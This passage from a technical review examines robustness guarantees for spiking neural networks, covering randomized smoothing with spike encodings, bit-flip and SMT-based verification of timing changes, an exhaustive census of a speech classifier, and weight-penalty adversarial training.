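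These proofs require running the network many times. For each image, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the most likely class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on how often the network predicts it. This took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per image from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. At that rate, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 42 hours. A spiking network repeats its computation at every time step, which multiplies the work further.

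More runs also bring diminishing returns. Even if all $n$ runs agree, the lower bound on $p$ is $\alpha^{1/n}$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted error rate. At $\alpha = 0.001$, 100 unanimous runs give a radius of 1.5$\sigma$ and 100,000 give 3.8$\sigma$.

Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 is an $\ell_2$ change of 1.74. To certify robustness to a change of that size with $\sigma = 0.5$, the winning class would need 99.975% of the votes. With $\sigma = 1$ it would need 96%, but the noise would be as large as the whole range from black to white. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 and 37% at a radius of 1.

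### One random spike per pixel

Mukhoty and colleagues replaced the Gaussian noise with the spike generator itself. In the simplest case the network runs for one step, and a pixel of brightness $x_i$ produces a spike with probability $x_i$. The smoothed classifier averages the network's class scores $f(z)$ over all the spike patterns $z$ that the image could produce:

$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{Ber}(x)}[f(z)].$$

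If $p_a$ is the highest average score and $p_b$ the second highest, the prediction stays the same whenever $\|\delta\|_1 < (p_a - p_b)/2$.

The proof takes one pixel at a time. Let $A$ be a class's average score when the first pixel spikes, and $B$ its average score when that pixel is silent. Then $g(x) = x_1 A + (1 - x_1)B$ for that class, which is linear in $x_1$ with slope $A - B$. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, so the slope lies between −1 and 1. The same is true of every other pixel, so a total change of $\|\delta\|_1$ can move any class's score by at most $\|\delta\|_1$. The top class's score may fall by that amount while the runner-up's rises by the same amount, so the theorem divides the gap between them by two.

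In practice, Mukhoty and colleagues estimate only the leading class's share of the votes, $p$, and assume that the runner-up has the rest, so the radius becomes $p - 0.5$. A class with 90% of the votes has a radius of 0.4, or 102 grey levels in total.

The certified radius can never exceed 0.5, even with a better proof. For example, suppose the base classifier outputs "cat" whenever one particular pixel does not spike. If that pixel is black, it never spikes, so "cat" gets every vote. Raising its brightness to 0.5 makes it spike half the time, which ties the vote. Gaussian noise has no such limit, because any noisy image could have come from any original.

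### Several time steps

Rate-encoded networks normally run for several steps, with $T$ independent draws per pixel. For this case Mukhoty and colleagues proved that the prediction is stable if

$$\|\delta\|_1 < \frac{p - 0.5}{T \cdot 3^{\,T-1}}.$$

The denominator is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much a class's score can change per unit of change in the image. At $T = 4$ it is 108.

The certification procedure first runs the network ten times on freshly encoded copies of the image and picks the most frequent class. It then runs the network another 100 times, counts how often it predicts that class, and computes a lower confidence bound $p$ on the probability of that class, with an error rate of 0.01. If $p$ is below 0.5, the procedure abstains.

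Mukhoty and colleagues tested networks with four time steps on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet-100 (100 classes from ImageNet). The table gives certified accuracy after ordinary training. Its second column gives the radius in grey levels, summed over the whole image.

| $p - 0.5$ | Radius in grey levels | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | ImageNet-100 |
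|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.24 | 72.5% | 41.8% | 81.7% | 51.4% |
| 0.20 | 0.47 | 67.6% | 37.6% | 76.9% | 46.7% |
| 0.30 | 0.71 | 60.3% | 32.0% | 69.2% | 41.0% |
| 0.40 | 0.94 | 49.7% | 25.4% | 56.7% | 33.5% |
| 0.45 | 1.06 | 37.0% | 18.5% | 41.2% | 24.5% |

The radii in the second column are so small that the accuracies are less impressive than they look. The smallest possible change to an 8-bit image is one grey level in one colour value, and the first four radii are too small to cover even that. The radius in the last row covers that change but nothing larger, and Mukhoty and colleagues call their radii "not entirely vacuous" because of it. Adversarial training raised the last CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 37.0% to 38.8%.

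The last row also understates the networks' robustness because 100 votes are too few. At an error rate of 0.01, 100 unanimous votes give a lower bound of 0.955 on the true share, while 99 out of 100 give about 0.936, which is below the required 0.95, so one dissenting run excludes an image. An image whose true share is 0.98 gets 100 unanimous votes only 13% of the time, although with many more votes it would be certified almost every time.

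### A smaller constant

Mukhoty and colleagues also attacked these networks with PGD under $\ell_1$ budgets of up to 4/255. They found a gap between the accuracy under attack and the accuracy they could certify, and remark that the bound "can perhaps be improved". The bound can be improved a lot. The argument for this, given below, is an inference from their one-step theorem and does not seem to appear in any published work on spiking networks.

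Lay the $T$ copies of the image end to end and treat them as one long input. Each value in the long input now gets exactly one random draw, so the one-step theorem applies, and the prediction is stable as long as the long input changes by less than $p - 0.5$ in total. Changing the image by $\delta$ changes every copy by $\delta$, for a total of $T\,\|\delta\|_1$. The prediction is therefore stable if

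$$\|\delta\|_1 < \frac{p - 0.5}{T}.$$

The derivative with respect to one pixel is the sum of $T$ derivatives, one per draw, and each lies between −1 and 1.

The factor $3^{T-1}$ comes from the algebra of the original proof. Mukhoty and colleagues write the average score as a polynomial in the pixel's brightness $x$ and add up the absolute values of its coefficients, even though many have opposite signs and would cancel. This gives a bound of $T(1+2x)^{T-1}$, which equals $T$ for a black pixel. They then use the worst case, $x = 1$.

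The same constant follows from a proof for conventional networks in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021). Each random spike can be generated by drawing a threshold uniformly between 0 and 1 and letting the pixel spike if its brightness exceeds the threshold. With the same threshold, the original and altered pixels produce different spikes only if the threshold falls between their brightness values, which happens with probability $|\delta_i|$. Over all pixels and all $T$ draws, the chance of any difference is at most $T\,\|\delta\|_1$. If no spike differs, the network receives the same input and produces the same vote.

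The next table gives the largest radius that each constant allows, with a perfect vote of $p = 1$.

| Time steps | $T \cdot 3^{T-1}$ | Largest radius, in grey levels | Largest radius with constant $T$, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 127.5 | 127.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 21.3 | 63.8 |
| 3 | 27 | 4.7 | 42.5 |
| 4 | 108 | 1.2 | 31.9 |
| 8 | 17,496 | 0.007 | 15.9 |

With the published constant, no 8-bit image can have a useful certificate at five or more steps. The smaller constant increases every radius at $T = 4$ by a factor of 27 without any reruns, because the votes are the same. The 37.0% of CIFAR-10 images in the last row of the earlier table are then robust to a total change of 28 grey levels instead of one.

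Not much further improvement is possible. Suppose the base classifier outputs "cat" only if one black pixel does not spike in any of the four steps. Brightening that pixel to 0.159 makes it spike at least once half the time, which ties the vote. So for an image with one fully black value, no proof that treats the network as a black box can certify a radius above 0.159, or about 40 grey levels.

Even the best radius in the table for four steps, 0.125, is about 770 times smaller than the $\ell_1$ change of about 96 that the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 allows on a CIFAR-10 image. The radius is so small because the proof holds only if the expected number of altered input spikes stays below one half. When both images use the same thresholds, the 8/255 change alters about 385 of the 12,288 input spikes on average.

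Both constants grow with $T$, so the guarantee weakens with longer runs under either one. In the experiments of Mukhoty and colleagues, going from four steps to eight raised the accuracy of a single run on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 79.6% to 83.8% and lowered its accuracy under PGD from 37.4% to 32.5%. They take the drop as confirmation of their theory, but it is consistent with both constants. Doubling the steps from four to eight shrinks the radius by a factor of 162 with their constant and by a factor of two with the smaller one, and an attack result of this kind can't be used to distinguish between the two constants.

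The threshold argument extends to newer encodings. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks*, divide the brightness range into $N$ equal intervals and randomly round each pixel to one end of its interval. With $N = 1$ this is rate encoding, and as $N$ grows it approaches direct encoding. They test the method with attacks, but the same argument would also give a certificate. A change of $|\delta_i|$ alters the rounded value with probability up to $N|\delta_i|$, so the constant becomes $NT$. The provable radius therefore shrinks as the input becomes less random, and it goes to zero in the limit of direct encoding.

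Levine and Feizi also point out that their proof doesn't need the thresholds of different pixels to be independent, so all pixels can share one. An 8-bit image has only 255 distinct thresholds, and running the network once for each gives the exact average. For a spiking network with $T$ steps, one could use $T$ evenly spaced thresholds and shift them together through the 255 positions. The constant is still $T$, and 255 runs would give an exact certificate instead of a statistical one. The network would have to be accurate on spikes generated this way, and nobody seems to have tried this approach.

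### What the vote does not cover

A chip that encodes the image once and outputs that single result is not running the certified classifier. A single run correctly classified 79.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, while a vote over ten runs correctly classified 83.2%.

The certificate does constrain single runs, because it limits how fast the winning share can fall. If the share is at least 0.95 and the network has four steps, a total change of ten grey levels can lower it by at most 0.157. A single run on the altered image then gives the certified class at least 79% of the time. At the edge of the radius, the certificate guarantees only that the class wins more than half of the runs. An attacker who stays just inside the edge can't change the winner, but can make the vote too close for a finite number of runs to settle. Cohen and colleagues note that this forces the prediction procedure to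 abstain. On unaltered ImageNet images, their procedure abstained 12% of the time with 100 runs and 1% with 10,000.

The device also has to draw new random numbers for each image. If it reuses the same sequence, an attacker who knows that sequence faces one fixed network, and the average over random sequences is irrelevant.

The theorem for several steps assumes a static image, with the same firing probability for a pixel at every step. The long-input argument also allows a sequence of different frames, and guarantees stability as long as the changes over all frames total less than $p - 0.5$. Both results assume that the attacker changes the input before it is encoded. Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and Gu (2025), in *Improving Generalization and Robustness in SNNs Through Signed Rate Encoding*, observe that the encoder may not be part of the model, which leaves the encoded spikes exposed. A certificate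 for pixel brightness doesn't cover their attack, which uses gradients to choose at most $k$ spikes to change at each time step.

Event-camera data are already spikes, so they need no encoding. Passing a binary grid through the rate encoder would return the same grid, because an entry of 0 never fires and an entry of 1 always does. The vote would be unanimous, but the certificate could not cover even one flipped event, because that is a change of 1, twice the largest possible radius.

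### Random bit flips

For binary data, the noise must flip entries. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) keep each entry with a fixed probability and otherwise change it to another value, in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*. From the top class's share of the votes, they compute how many entries an attacker may change, anywhere in the input, without changing the winning class. This is a true $\ell_0$ certificate, which S-IBP and S-CROWN don't provide, and it holds for any base classifier.

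Suppose the noise flips each entry with probability 0.2, and the attacker flips one entry. In the noisy copies, that entry shows its original value 80% of the time before the attack and 20% of the time after it. The worst base classifier votes for the right class whenever it sees the original value. That supplies 0.8 of the votes before the attack and only 0.2 after it. Any remaining votes, $p - 0.8$, come from copies that show the flipped value, and these become four times as common. The class keeps its majority if

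$$0.2 + 4(p - 0.8) > 0.5,$$

so it needs more than 87.5% of the votes. For two flipped entries, the same reasoning requires 96.9%, and for three, 99.2%.

It is unclear whether a spiking network could reach such shares, because event grids are mostly empty. If 5% of the 23,120 entries in a ten-step N-MNIST recording hold an event, flipping a fifth of all entries deletes about 230 of the 1,156 real events and adds about 4,400 false ones.

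For sparse data, one remedy is to flip ones and zeros with different probabilities, a scheme by Bojchevski and colleagues described in *Discrete Randomized Smoothing Meets Quantum Computing* (2024). For example, deleting each event with probability 0.6 and adding an event to each empty entry with probability 0.01 would give the network about 460 real events and 220 false ones. The next table gives the share of votes that the winning class must exceed under each kind of noise. The figures are calculated from the worst-case theorem of Lee and colleagues, not measured in experiments.

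| Attacker's change | Flip every entry with probability 0.2 | Delete with probability 0.6, add with probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one event | 87.5% | 69.7% |
| Add one event | 87.5% | 82.5% |
| Move one event to an empty bin | 96.9% | 89.0% |
| Move two events | 99.3% | 99.5% |

The unequal noise makes it easier to certify robustness to one moved event, but not to two. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) allows a separate flip probability for every bit, so one could add more noise in time bins where the network tolerates it.

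The method also works on grids that count events. The noise used by Lee and colleagues can replace a count with any other count up to a fixed maximum, and the certificate treats each altered entry as one change, however much the count changes. Yu and colleagues point out that earlier attacks which add or remove spikes work only on binary grids, while their timing attack also works on integer grids.

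Lee and colleagues tested their certificates on images and molecules. No one seems to have published a bit-flip certificate for a spiking network or an event stream, so it is unknown how accurate such a network would remain under this noise. The certificate would in any case cover changes to only a handful of events, and noise strong enough for it to cover jitter in every event would probably hide the digit too.

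## Exact checks of small sets of timing changes

Checking every allowed change can also give a guarantee that covers a handful of events. On a time grid, an event can only move by whole bins, so the set of altered inputs is finite, and a program can check all of them if the budget for changes is small enough. Unless it runs out of time, the program gives an exact answer by either finding a change that alters the prediction or showing that none exists.

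Two kinds of program can check a small set of timing changes exactly. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a list of logical and arithmetical conditions and either finds values that meet them all or proves that there are none. A direct search runs the network on every altered input and compares the predictions. A solver can in principle rule out thousands of inputs with one argument, and it can handle inputs that vary continuously, which a direct search can't. But on small sets of timing changes, direct search has been far quicker.

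### A spiking network as a list of conditions

The translation gives each neuron two variables at each time step, one for its membrane potential and one for its spike. The update rule then links these variables. Take the example neuron with a leak factor of 0.5, a threshold of 1, and input events of weight 0.6 at steps 1, 2 and 3 of four. For every step $t$, the conditions are

$$u[t] = 0.5\,u[t-1]\,(1-s[t-1]) + 0.6\,x[t], \qquad s[t] = 1 \text{ exactly when } u[t] \ge 1.$$

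Suppose the attacker may move one event to a neighbouring empty step. Only the last event has an empty neighbour, so the allowed inputs are $x = (1,1,1,0)$ and $x = (1,1,0,1)$. The claim is that the neuron fires at least once, so the last condition given to the solver is the opposite, that the neuron never fires.

The solver works through cases, each of which fixes which spikes occur. Every potential is then a weighted sum, so the solver can check the remaining conditions with linear arithmetic. With the original input, the neuron fires at step 3, so the last condition fails. With the third event at step 4, the neuron never fires, and every condition holds. The solver returns "satisfiable" together with this input, which is a counterexample. If the threshold were 0.8, the potential of 0.9 at step 2 would make the neuron fire with either input. The solver would then return "unsatisfiable",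 which would prove robustness.

This translation is exact, whereas S-CROWN loses precision by covering both firing and silence with a single range. The drawback is the number of cases, since twenty neurons running for five steps have 100 possible spikes and so up to $2^{100}$ combinations. Solvers skip most of these by recording why one case failed and discarding all others that fail for the same reason, but there may still be too many left to check.

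Banerjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *SMT-Based Modeling and Verification of Spiking Neural Networks*, applied the idea to robustness using Microsoft Research's Z3 solver. They tested it on MNIST and on Iris, a table of measurements from 150 flowers. They used rate encoding and let the attacker flip at most $\Delta$ entries of the resulting spike train. This is a true $\ell_0$ limit, so on small networks the method gives the guarantee that Liang and colleagues could not. However, the guarantee covers only one draw of the spike train, because the method starts from spikes the encoder has already drawn.

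In *Towards Efficient Formal Verification of Spiking Neural Network*, Seong, Kim and Ko (2024) re-ran this approach as a baseline. Their networks had one hidden layer and ran for five time steps, and the attacker could flip a single entry. Z3 did not prove any of the 14 MNIST test images robust. With 10 hidden neurons, it found a counterexample for all 14, after about an hour on average. With 20, it found counterexamples for 12, after about 13 hours each, and had returned no result for the other two after nearly three days.

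### Shifting a pixel's only spike

Seong and colleagues replaced rate encoding with time-to-first-spike encoding. Every pixel must fire exactly once in their version, so the attacker shifts spike times instead of flipping entries. If $x_i$ is the original spike time of pixel $i$ and $s_i$ the altered one, the budget is

$$\sum_i |s_i - x_i| \le \Delta.$$

With $\Delta = 1$, the attacker can shift one pixel's spike by one step.

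The conditions for the network also become simpler. The neurons don't leak, so the potential at any step is the sum of the weights of all inputs that have fired by then. A neuron fires one step after this sum first reaches the threshold, or at the last step if it never does. The network predicts the class whose output neuron fires first. The solver looks for allowed spike times that make another output neuron fire no later than the predicted one.

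The table shows results for five time steps and 14 images per network. The times are averages for the images that proved robust to a shift.

| Data and hidden neurons | One flip: robust / not / no answer | One shift: robust / not | Z3, one shift | Direct search, one shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 | 0 / 14 / 0 | 11 / 3 | 44 minutes | 0.16 s |
| MNIST, 20 | 0 / 12 / 2 | 12 / 2 | 4.7 hours | 0.17 s |
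| Fashion-MNIST, 10 | 0 / 1 / 13 | 3 / 11 | 51 minutes | 0.18 s |
| Fashion-MNIST, 20 | 0 / 1 / 13 | 5 / 9 | 3.9 hours | 0.17 s |

Seong and colleagues credit the improvement over flips to the smaller set of altered inputs. They prove that the difference in size is exponential if the budget grows in proportion to the size of the input and the network runs for at least eight steps. This theorem explains little about the table, because with 784 pixels and five steps there are 3,920 ways to flip one entry and at most 1,568 ways to shift one spike, a ratio of only 2.5. The networks also differed, and with 20 hidden neurons the rate-encoded one was 61% accurate and the other 79%.

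The solver, Z3, seems to have been the bottleneck. For 20 hidden neurons, the conditions on the hidden layer's potentials contain 62,720 terms of the form "add this weight if this pixel has fired by now". Z3's running time rose exponentially as the number of time steps increased from five to eight, even though a budget of one step allows about the same number of altered inputs however many time steps there are.

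### Running every altered input

Direct search runs the network on each allowed set of spike times in turn, without a solver, and stops at the first changed prediction. If no prediction changes, the image is robust. Seong and colleagues got the same results as with Z3, up to 100,000 times faster. The same search should also solve the one-flip problem in about a second per image, since it requires only 3,920 runs. If so, most of the speedup came from dropping the solver rather than from the new encoding.

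The running time grows only about linearly with the number of neurons and time steps, so the search is feasible for larger networks. For an MNIST network with 512 hidden neurons and 256 time steps, it took 5 seconds per image with a total shift of one and 29 minutes with a total shift of two. All 14 images tested were robust to both shifts.

The search is practical only for small budgets because each further step of total shift multiplies the number of altered inputs by a few hundred. At the same speed, a total shift of three would take roughly a week per image, and a total shift of four would take years. As printed, the algorithm lists only shifts that add up to exactly $\Delta$, so a proof for a budget of two also requires the search for a budget of one. Seong and colleagues ran both searches.

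These budgets are also small in terms of brightness. With 256 time steps, one step corresponds to about one grey level, so the longest searches cover a total change of about two grey levels over the whole image. With five steps, one step corresponds to about 64 grey levels. In the tests with 512 hidden neurons, the number of robust images rose from 11 at 64 time steps to 14 at 192, but the same shift in steps is a smaller change in brightness at 192.

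Seong and colleagues also trained a network on the complete set of altered inputs, using the original predictions as labels, and images that had failed the check became robust. This is adversarial training that covers every allowed change, which is feasible only for sets this small.

### Networks that send only changes

Das (2025), in *Modeling and Verification of Sigma Delta Neural Networks*, used Z3 on sigma-delta networks, which are related to SNNs and designed for video. A unit in a sigma-delta network rounds its value and sends only the difference from the previous frame, and the receiving unit adds up these differences. In one of Das's examples, an input takes the values 1.2, 3.2, 3.3, 2.9 and 4 over five frames, which round to 1, 3, 3, 3 and 4. The unit sends 1, 2, 0, 0 and 1, and the receiving unit's running total matches the rounded values. The network picks a class at every frame,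 and its prediction is the majority over all frames.

The threat model limits how many frames may change, how many values may change in each of those frames, and by how much. Das built test sequences of 4, 8, 16 or 32 MNIST images, each similar to the one before, and trained a network for each length. The networks' accuracies were between 92% and 95%. Each experiment used ten sequences, with a time limit of one hour per sequence. Das reports no layer sizes with the results, so the running times are hard to compare with those of Seong and colleagues.

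The loss of whole frames was the easiest change to check. With one of four frames lost, Z3 found counterexamples for six of the ten sequences and took 84 seconds on average to reach a verdict. It also resolved every sequence of 16 frames, in less than ten minutes on average. At 32 frames, it resolved one sequence out of ten when 30% of the frames could be lost, and none at 40%. Limited changes to some pixels in some frames were much harder to check. Z3 resolved most sequences of four and eight frames, but ran out of time on every sequence of 16 or 32.

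Das also tried adding conditions that limit each unit's running total to a range, which made the solver up to 3.5 times faster. As printed, the formula for this range is correct only if no weight is negative. For example, if two inputs between 0 and 1 have weights 1 and −1, their weighted sum can be anything from −1 to 1, but the formula allows only 0. A range that is too narrow can exclude a real counterexample, so a "robust" result obtained with it doesn't prove robustness. The figures in the previous paragraph come from the version without these ranges.

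Longer sequences were harder to break, which Das takes as evidence that temporal context makes the network more robust. The update rule suggests a simpler explanation. The differences cancel when the receiving unit adds them up, so, apart from the biases, the output at each frame depends only on that frame. The frames interact only in the majority vote, and a vote among four frames is easier to change than a vote among sixteen. All ten four-frame sequences also passed the test with 10% of frames lost, but this result is trivial because Das rounds the number of lost frames, and 10% of four rounds to zero.

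When inputs vary continuously, checking them one by one is impossible, so it is not an alternative to using a solver. In *Configuring Safe Spiking Neural Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems through Formal Verification*, Gupta, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) used a mixed-integer programming solver to check whether the outputs of spiking controllers stay within a safe range for every possible input. They tested five benchmark controllers. The one for a double pendulum was unsafe with one, two or three time steps and safe with four, although its average error already met the target at three. *Model based verification of spiking neural networks in cyber physical systems* instead models a car-following controller as a set of timed automata, which are state machines with clocks.

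### A census of one speech classifier

Dikmen (2026), in *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, ran a direct search on a network with 3.3 million weights, about eight times as many as the largest network Seong and colleagues checked. The data set was Spiking Speech Commands, which contains recordings of 35 spoken words, converted to event streams by a cochlea model. The network follows the published SpikeSCR design and classifies 86.1% of the validation recordings correctly. Its input is an integer grid of event counts, with 140 frequency features and up to 200 time bins of 5 ms each.

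The only allowed change is to move one count to the bin just before or after it, within the same feature, which is the smallest timing change the grid can represent. This keeps the total count the same. Unlike the retiming attacks of Yu and colleagues, it can move a count into a bin that already contains events. Dikmen selected 100 recordings, two or three per word, without looking at the network's predictions. Each recording has between 3,633 and 12,014 possible moves. Dikmen ran the network on all 725,070 altered inputs and kept every prediction instead of stopping at the first failure.

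| Effect of the move | Number of moves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction unchanged | 699,250 | 96.44% |
| Correct to wrong | 5,157 | 0.71% |
| Wrong to correct | 9,031 | 1.25% |
| Wrong to a different wrong class | 11,632 | 1.60% |

Among the moves that left the prediction unchanged, 88% still changed the output of the last block of layers. A proof based on ranges would therefore have to track the effects of nearly all of these moves through the whole network.

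The network classified 84 of the 100 unaltered recordings correctly. Picking a recording at random and then one of its moves at random gives an expected accuracy of 84.54%. A little timing noise appears to help on average because helpful moves add about 1.35 percentage points and harmful ones subtract about 0.8. An attacker would use only the harmful moves. Of the 84 recordings first classified correctly, 13 had at least one harmful move, so the worst-case accuracy on these 100 recordings is 71%.

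Certified accuracy equals accuracy under the best possible attack here, because 71 recordings stayed correctly classified under every allowed timing change and each of the 13 that did not has a counterexample.

The harmful moves were concentrated in a few recordings. Five recordings accounted for 93.21% of them, and two of those five accounted for 68.47%. Another recording had only one harmful move among 6,941.

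### What a cheaper search would have missed

With the complete results, Dikmen could calculate how many of the 13 breakable recordings a smaller search would have found. The simplest search tries the same number of random moves on each of the 84 recordings. Another concentrates its random moves on the 21 recordings where the predicted class had the smallest lead over the runner-up. A third uses a surrogate gradient to compute how this lead responds to each entry of the grid, then first tries the moves that should shrink it most. The counts for the random searches are expected values, while the gradient ranking gives a fixed count.

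| Total number of runs | Random moves | Random moves, smallest leads | Gradient ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 840 | 3.71 | 6.03 | 4 |
| 8,400 | 7.61 | 9.42 | 7 |
| 84,000 | 10.30 | 11.05 | 11 |

At 8,400 runs, or 100 per recording, the gradient ranking did slightly worse than chance. Stopping there would have given a robust accuracy of 77% instead of 71%. Searching only the recordings with the smallest leads misses the recording with a single harmful move, which ranks 44th out of 84 by the size of its lead.

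For two recordings, the first harmful move came 4,509th and 5,612th in the gradient ranking. Finding all 13 this way takes 461,380 runs, which is 73.45% of the complete search of the 84 recordings. Confirming that there are no others would still require the remaining runs. Dikmen computed the ranking from the unaltered input only and did not test iterative attacks or other surrogates, which might do better.

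Dikmen repeated the census on two smaller networks, A and B, which have the same design but different random seeds. Both networks use 10 ms time bins and all 700 frequency channels, which gives 1,297,705 possible moves on the same 100 recordings.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy | 72.28% | 72.53% |
| Moves that change the prediction | 3,564 | 18,566 |
| Moves from correct to wrong | 790 | 15,773 |
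| Recordings first classified correctly | 73 | 75 |
| Correct and robust to every move | 67 | 70 |

The share of moves that change a prediction is a poor measure of how many recordings an attacker can break. Networks A and B are almost equally accurate, and moves change B's prediction 5.21 times as often as A's, yet B has the higher worst-case accuracy. Four recordings account for 15,760 of B's 15,773 harmful moves. A misclassifies all four before any move is made, so no move in those recordings can count as harmful to A.

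### What the 71% covers

The census is exact for single moves. A recording that withstands every single move may still fail when two counts move, and checking all pairs would take about 26 million runs per recording, some 3,600 times as many as the census needed. Real jitter would shift many events at once. Dikmen also notes that a real delay may not cross a bin boundary, which would leave the network's input unchanged.

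The result is also exact only for this trained network and these 100 recordings, and it is much weaker evidence about the rest of the recordings. If the 84 correctly classified recordings were a random sample, 13 failures would be consistent with a true share of breakable recordings from about 9% to 25%.

The result also depends on how the network runs. A direct search tests the actual program, including its rounding errors, while an SMT proof in real arithmetic assumes exact calculation. Rounding can matter when a neuron's potential is almost exactly at the threshold. Dikmen ran the census on a GPU, then repeated on a CPU the 25,820 moves that had changed a prediction. The two processors gave different predictions for 26 of these moves, but all 13 recordings remained breakable. Dikmen did not repeat the 699,250 moves that had not changed a prediction, so a few of them might do so on the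 CPU.

Batching had a much larger effect. Networks usually process many recordings together, and when the published SpikeSCR code rearranges data inside the attention layers, it joins values from different recordings in a batch along the time axis of a single neuron. The neuron's membrane potential then carries over from one recording to the next. Reversing the order of the recordings within batches of 256 changed 531 of 9,981 predictions, though accuracy only fell from 86.33% to 85.86%. Once Dikmen kept the recordings separate at these neurons, their order made no difference.

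The census processed one recording at a time, so this mixing did not affect it, but its results don't apply to batches. In the original batches, eight of the 100 recordings get a different label than they do alone, and two of the 13 breakable ones are misclassified before any event is moved. An attacker might be able to change a recording's label without altering it, by controlling what else is in the batch. The census does not cover this attack because its threat model allows changes only to the recording.

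## Training experiments that penalise weights and gradients

Certificates and exact checks assess a network after training. Regularised training is meant to make a network less sensitive to small input changes, and the evidence that it works comes from attacking the trained network. One approach penalises the weights, which help determine how far a disturbance spreads from layer to layer. Another penalises the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which attackers use to find harmful changes.

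Every accuracy below is the share of the whole test set that the network classifies correctly. The attacker may change each input value by up to 8/255, and the networks that classify ordinary images use direct encoding unless the text says otherwise.

### Counting the spikes that change

Ding, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *SNN-RAT*, combined a weight penalty with adversarial examples and called the result regularised adversarial training (RAT). They begin by measuring how much an attack disturbs the spikes inside the network. Let $s^l(t)$ be the spikes of layer $l$ at step $t$ for the original image, and $\tilde{s}^l(t)$ the spikes for the altered image. The distance $D_l$ between the two spike trains is given by

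$$D_l^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \|s^l(t)-\tilde{s}^l(t)\|_2^2 .$$

Because spikes are 0 or 1, the squared distance is the number of time steps at which the two spike trains differ. When a darker pixel changed the example neuron's output from 0 0 1 0 to 0 0 0 1, the squared distance was 2. Deleting the spike would have given a squared distance of 1. The measure depends on both the timing and the number of spikes, but a delay of one step counts the same as a delay of five.

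The main theorem limits how much this distance can grow in a layer with weights $W$ and threshold $\theta$:

$$D_l^2 \le \frac{\Lambda^2}{\theta^2}\, D_{l-1}^2 + \Gamma .$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can lengthen a vector of −1s, 0s and 1s, which are the possible differences between two spike values. $\Lambda$ is hard to compute, but it can't exceed the largest singular value of $W$, which is the largest factor by which $W$ can lengthen any vector. The constant $\Gamma$ covers the effects of the threshold and the reset.

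Ding and colleagues therefore push the singular values towards 1. After each training update, they change the weights of every layer by the rule

$$W \leftarrow W - \beta\,(W W^\top W - W).$$

The update rule turns a singular value $\sigma$ of the weight matrix $W$ into $\sigma - \beta(\sigma^3 - \sigma)$, which lowers values above 1 and raises values between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 0.001$, a singular value of 2 becomes 1.994, and it would take about 730 updates to reach 1.1 if nothing else changed the weights. The rule is equivalent to one step of gradient descent on the penalty $\tfrac14\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2$, so it acts as a regulariser even though the loss has no extra term. Raising the small singular values is meant to stop the training signal from fading as it passes back through the layers, and doesn't limit disturbances.

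The adversarial examples come from four single-step attacks, one of which is chosen at random for each batch. Two use FGSM, and two use FGSM with a random first step. In each pair, one attack computes the gradient through every time step, and the other uses a faster approximation based only on average firing rates. In a timing test, the full computation took nearly three times as long. The training attacks can change each pixel by at most 2/255, a quarter of the limit in the tests.

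### Why the weight penalty gives no certificate

A chain of such layer bounds looks like the beginning of a robustness proof, but the constant $\Gamma$ is too large. For a layer with $N$ neurons that keep a fraction $\lambda$ of their potential at each step, the theorem sets

$$\Gamma = \frac{N\,T(T+1)}{\lambda}\left[\frac{\gamma}{\theta}+\left(\frac{\gamma}{\theta}\right)^2\right],$$

where $\gamma$ is at least as large as the biggest input that any neuron in the layer can receive in one step. A neuron that starts at zero can fire within $T$ steps only if this input is at least $\theta/T$. Putting $\gamma = \theta/T$ into the formula gives $\Gamma \ge N(T+1)^2/T$, which is more than $NT$. But the layer has only $NT$ places where a spike can change, so the bound allows all of them to change, however small $\Lambda$ is. This calculation is an inference from the published formulas. Ding and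 colleagues acknowledge that the constant rests on "a very loose constraint" and concentrate on $\Lambda$.

The theorem would be false without the constant. Suppose that 100 neurons each sit 0.05 below their threshold, and one extra input spike reaches all of them with a weight of 0.1. The largest singular value of these weights is 1, but the extra spike makes all 100 neurons fire, so the squared distance grows from 1 to 100 in a single layer. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) identifies neurons close to their threshold as a key source of vulnerability. Penalties on the membrane potential act on these neurons more directly than penalties on the weights do.

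The penalty doesn't fully control the amplification of the weighted sums either. For a convolutional layer, it rearranges the filters into a matrix and adjusts its singular values. A 3-by-3 filter with nine weights of 1/3 has a singular value of 1 in this form, but it triples the brightness of a uniform image. The networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's weighted sums by factors the penalty doesn't cover. Because the image enters the first layer as real numbers, a theorem about spike trains can't limit how many first-layer spikes change when the image changes by 8/255.

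The penalty still appears to reduce disturbances in practice. In a residual network on CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues measured smaller spike distances under attack at every layer with the penalty than without it.

### What the weight penalty adds

Ding and colleagues used VGG-11, a plain stack of layers, and WideResNet-16 (WRN-16), a residual network in which shortcut connections add a block's input to its output. Both ran for eight time steps. The PGD attack took seven steps of size 0.01. In the table, the arrows point from the results of ordinary training to those of RAT.

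| Data and network | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 93.1% → 90.7% | 12.8% → 45.2% | 0.0% → 21.2% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-16 | 94.4% → 92.7% | 14.1% → 50.8% | 0.0% → 22.7% |
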